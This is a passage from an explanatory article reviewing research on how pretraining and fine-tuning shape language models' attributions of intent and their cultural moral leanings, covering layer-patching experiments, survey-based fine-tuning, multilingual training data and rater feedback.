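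Chance alone would hardly produce Gemma's gap of 0.51, or even Llama's 0.24, over 283 runs, so some of the asymmetry was probably there before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may have strengthened it, or may simply have made the models better at answering the question. Raimondi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning amplifies asymmetries already latent in the base model.

Stories with undisputed answers would help to settle whether a base model's small side-effect gap reflects how it judges intent. For example, one man could throw a stone through a window while another trips and falls against it. If the model rates both acts as equally intentional, its ratings don't track intent, and the small gap means little.

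The human figures come from an earlier study in which 22 people rated 20 of the 80 stories. Those ratings are enough to show that people have a sizeable gap, but not that Gemma 2 9B's gap is larger. All the stories were in English, so the results can't show whether fine-tuning brought the models closer to English speakers in particular.

The ratings also measure how much intent a model attributes, not how much that intent counts toward blame, and a change in attribution can be mistaken for a change in weight. If blame rose by 0.5 points for every point of attributed intent both before and after fine-tuning, the 1.36-point growth in Llama's gap would add $0.5 \times 1.36 = 0.68$ points to the difference in blame between the harmful and helpful versions. A researcher who varied only the side effect would record this as a larger outcome effect. If the intent effect had been 3 and the outcome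 effect 2, the intent share would fall from 0.60 to 0.53, even though the weight of attributed intent had not changed.

### Swapping in part of the base model

Raimondi and colleagues also tried to find where in the tuned models the gap arises. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which adjusts a long list of numbers for every piece of the text. The researchers compared these numbers for harmful and helpful stories. The differences were small throughout the base models but larger in the tuned ones, especially in the middle and later layers.

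They then used a technique called layer patching, which works as follows:

1. Give the same story to the base model and the tuned model.
2. At one layer, replace the tuned model's numbers with the base model's.
3. Let the tuned model's remaining layers finish the calculation, and record the rating.
4. Do this for all 80 stories and calculate the gap.
5. Repeat the whole procedure for every other layer.

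Patching the most effective layer reduced the gap from 1.60 to 0.00 in Llama, from 1.67 to 0.00 in Mistral and from 3.83 to 0.03 in Gemma 2 9B. Patching doesn't retrain the model, but it requires access to the base version.

This is good evidence that the gap depends on something fine-tuning changed, but it doesn't show that a single layer causes it. Each layer's activations depend on all the earlier layers, so a patched model is in effect the lower part of the base model joined to the upper part of the tuned one. When the researchers tested the patched models' general abilities, they patched layer 11 of 32 in Llama, layer 15 of 32 in Mistral and layer 19 of 42 in Gemma. Patching at these layers left only a small gap, so the tuned upper layers don't produce much of a gap on their own.

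A patch could also close the gap by undoing the model's ability to follow the question. Raimondi and colleagues report the gaps after patching but not the average ratings behind them, so we can't tell whether the patched models still distinguished clear cases or went back to giving ratings near the middle of the scale.

The patched models' average accuracy on four general tests was only 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points lower than the tuned models'. But Mistral's average combines a loss of 9.8 points on a test of common misconceptions with a gain of 5.9 on a broad test of knowledge. Both changes brought it closer to the base model, which hints that patching undid some of the tuning. Patched Llama kept nearly all of its improvement on the misconceptions test, so patching doesn't always undo so much.

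### Visible after tuning, but planted before

A bias that appears only after fine-tuning may still originate in pretraining. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested this for 32 cognitive biases in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. One was the tendency to judge a logically valid argument by how believable its conclusion is. On a scale from −1 to 1, the base models OLMo and T5 scored close to zero on this bias (0.04 and −0.03). After each model's usual fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50.

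The results suggest that the bias came more from the base model than from the fine-tuning data. When the researchers swapped the two fine-tuning datasets, most of the OLMo models still had negative scores and most of the T5 models still had positive ones. Across all 32 biases, models that shared a base resembled each other more than models that shared fine-tuning data. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had tuned.

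The groups were not sharply separated. On a measure that runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means perfectly distinct groups, grouping by base model scored 0.10 and grouping by fine-tuning data scored 0.03. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the pretraining text.

Still, it shows that comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can't by itself reveal where a bias comes from. Gemma 2 9B's side-effect gap is more than twice as large as those of the other two tuned models. Its pretraining, its fine-tuning, or both could explain the difference. Swapping the fine-tuning data between Gemma and Llama would test this directly, but Raimondi and colleagues didn't change the models' existing fine-tuning.

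Fine-tuning does seem to cause some other moral biases. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* found that models endorsed inaction more than people did. Most were also biased towards answering "no", so their advice could flip when the question was reworded. The study compared models with and without fine-tuning and concluded that both biases probably come from tuning models to be chatbots. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the comparison used three versions of Llama 3.1, including Centaur. A bias towards "no" would make a model look lenient when asked "Is Grace to blame?" and harsh when asked "Is Grace innocent?".

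Later stages of fine-tuning can also change how models reason about dilemmas. In preference tuning, a model learns from pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one as better. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) compared four models before and after this stage. In the larger ones, preference tuning generally shifted the reasoning towards rules and duties, though it also made the models more inclined to save the larger group of people.

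Attending more to rules doesn't necessarily mean attending more to intent, because some rules apply whatever a person intended. Someone who follows the rule "whoever breaks it pays for it" won't excuse an accident, though someone who follows "never intend harm" will.

### Training on survey answers

None of these experiments changed the cultural content of the training. Developers could do that through the mix of languages in the pretraining text, the content of the fine-tuning data, or the choice of people who give feedback. Of these, only fine-tuning seems to have been tested directly for its effect on attributed intent, and that test compared tuned models with untuned ones, not models tuned on data from different cultures. The evidence on cultural data concerns values rather than attributed intent.

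In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) fine-tuned models on answers to 15 WVS questions and tested them on six others. The data came from 12 countries, including Nigeria, Bangladesh, China and the United States. Each prompt described a real respondent in about 60 words, covering age, country, religion and general values, and the model had to predict that person's answer. Two of the six test questions were about morality, namely whether homosexuality is justifiable and whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife. The table shows how often the models predicted the exact answer on a ten-point scale.

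| | Homosexuality | Wife-beating |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B, before survey training | 9.9% | 18.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained on respondents' answers | 60.6% | 58.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained on pairs of answers | 47.6% | 62.8% |
| Tulu 3 70B, trained on pairs of answers | 52.3% | 79.0% |

In the pairs, one answer was the respondent's own and the other came from someone who had answered differently.

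Training on some questions changed a model's answers to moral questions outside the training set. Qwen's accuracy on the other four test questions, such as those about trust in the government and the importance of family, changed by less than 8 points and sometimes fell.

But this is weak evidence that Qwen learned how people in different countries judge. One of the training questions asked whether divorce is justifiable, which is close to the question about homosexuality. The respondents' descriptions also drew partly on their answers to the homosexuality question. And a model could score 52.6% across the six questions just by always giving the most common answer to each, regardless of country, while the two tuned versions of Qwen scored about 53%.

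On the wife-beating question, the tuned version of Tulu answered "never justifiable" for all 1,544 respondents. That is the most common answer, so the model scored 79%, its second-highest accuracy. But on a scale where 1 means "never", the average answer was 3.44 in Kenya and 2.23 in Nigeria, and the model's answers reflected none of the differences between countries. GPT-4o did the same without any survey training.

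The tuned models also underestimated how much people within a country disagree. Answers from the base version of Llama 3.1 70B varied slightly too much, about equally for WEIRD and other countries. In Tulu 3, a fine-tuned version of this model, the spread after the first stage of general fine-tuning was 81% of the human level for WEIRD countries and 43% for the others. After additional survey training, the figures were 76% and 33%, and only 11% for Nigeria. As with personas, a narrow spread doesn't by itself distort an intent share, but losing the differences between countries' averages would.

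Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, trained on much less data and aimed it at the groups a model represented worst. They had three models play 63 kinds of people from the United States, China and Slovakia, and asked how important God is in their lives. When Bielik, a Polish model, played an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, it answered 5 on a ten-point scale 90% of the time. The most common answer among real men of this kind was 10, which 37% gave.

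They then trained Bielik on how its five worst-matched groups had answered other WVS questions. Its error on the question about God fell by 16.8%, and its answers improved for all five groups. But the largest errors, which had been for American groups, were now for elderly Chinese people. Training a model on Yasawan judgments could similarly make it worse at representing Indo-Fijians, who live in the same country but weigh intent very differently. Researchers would notice this only if they tested both groups.

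Czolgowski and Iyasele also describe an earlier project, CultureLLM, which expands WVS questions into training examples for each culture. This training improved models' performance on other tasks, such as detecting offensive language. Survey training can therefore affect much more than survey answers, although detecting offensive language is very different from judging how far an accident excuses someone.

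In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, Luther and Brown (2025) call fine-tuning the most expensive way to change a model's cultural leaning and prompts the cheaper alternative. They say that attempts in Sweden and Japan had limited results. Fine-tuning can take little computing, since the training for Bielik used fewer than 1,200 examples and took less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor. Suitable data is harder to find. The World Values Survey (WVS), for example, has no questions about accidents, so its answers don't show a model how people weigh intent against outcome.

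### More languages in the training text

Adding text in more languages may not correct the skew, because improving a model's languages doesn't reliably bring it closer to their speakers' values, even though people who write about accidents in Danish or Hindi presumably judge them as Danish or Hindi speakers do. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, compared nine models from three families in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. They asked each model to imagine surveying random people about a topic, and checked whether the share of imagined people in favour varied across topics as it does in real surveys.

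Within Google's Gemma family, models with better language skills matched real opinion more closely in all four languages. Within the OLMo family, they did so only in Danish and Dutch. OpenAI's more capable models matched real opinion no better in Danish and Dutch, and worse in English and Portuguese.

In Danish, only one of the nine models was closer to American opinion than to local opinion, and in Dutch none was. In Portuguese, all nine were closer to American opinion than to opinion in Portuguese-speaking countries. In English, all nine were closer to American opinion than to opinion in other English-speaking countries.

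The Danish and Dutch results suggest that pretraining text matters. The models' Danish answers looked Danish, even though Danish makes up only a small part of the training text. Developers do most of their fine-tuning in English, so those answers should have looked American if the models' values came mainly from fine-tuning. Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that text in a language spoken mainly in one country expresses more uniform values. Portuguese text mixes writing from Brazil and Portugal, whose people differ on many of the topics, so adding more of it might do little for Brazilians unless developers also knew which texts were Brazilian.

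This evidence is still indirect. Rystrøm and colleagues compared finished models, which differ in much more than their mix of languages, and all four languages come from Western Europe. The models also answered inconsistently when asked about the same topic again. A cleaner experiment would train otherwise identical models on different mixes and give each one all four versions of a story like Grace's.

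General improvements to models don't reliably reduce the skew either. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models' scores for the morality of various acts in different countries matched WVS answers. None of the models had extra training on moral or cultural data. The correlation was 0.44 for an instruction-tuned Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, but only 0.04 for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.3 70B. It was 0.21 for the smallest version of GPT-2, a base model from 2019.

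Rebalancing the languages in the training data can't do much to make a model reflect the judgments of Yasawans or the Hadza, because they have written so little text. Developers would have to collect those judgments directly.

### Whose feedback?

Developers could also recruit raters from more countries. Some existing datasets might help. Rystrøm and colleagues mention PRISM, which records a diverse group of people's preferences about chatbot conversations, mostly in English, and Aya, a large set of example instructions and answers in many languages. Whether such feedback would change how a model treats accidents depends partly on how much influence it has at this stage of training.

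Fine-tuning may change the weighting less than one would expect. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through fine-tuning. They asked the models 550 questions at regular intervals, on topics such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. The first stage, in which a model learns from example answers, usually set its stance.

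When the researchers trained a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, with almost all of the increase in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-generated tasks and answers, barely changed neutrality and raised support for immigration by 0.15.

WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides, so the new model probably picked up that tendency. If developers use an existing chatbot to write cultural examples in Hindi or Swahili, a model trained on them may likewise learn that chatbot's judgments of accidents.

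Preference tuning on a standard dataset usually changed the models' stances less. On the three topics for which Bhatia and colleagues give figures, most shifts were under 0.15, and the largest was a rise of 0.27 in support for action on climate change. Their explanation is that the better and worse answers in such datasets tend to express nearly the same values, so choosing between them teaches the model little about values. When they built pairs whose answers clearly disagreed, preference tuning could change the models' stances, and how much depended on the training method.

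Changing the raters can affect how much weight a model gives to intent only if some of the pairs they compare include one answer that excuses Grace and another that blames her for the death. Suppose raters in Fiji and Canada compare two answers that both say she isn't to blame because she thought the powder was sugar. The raters can choose only the clearer or politer answer, so their choices won't teach the model how they judge accidents, even if the two groups disagree completely.
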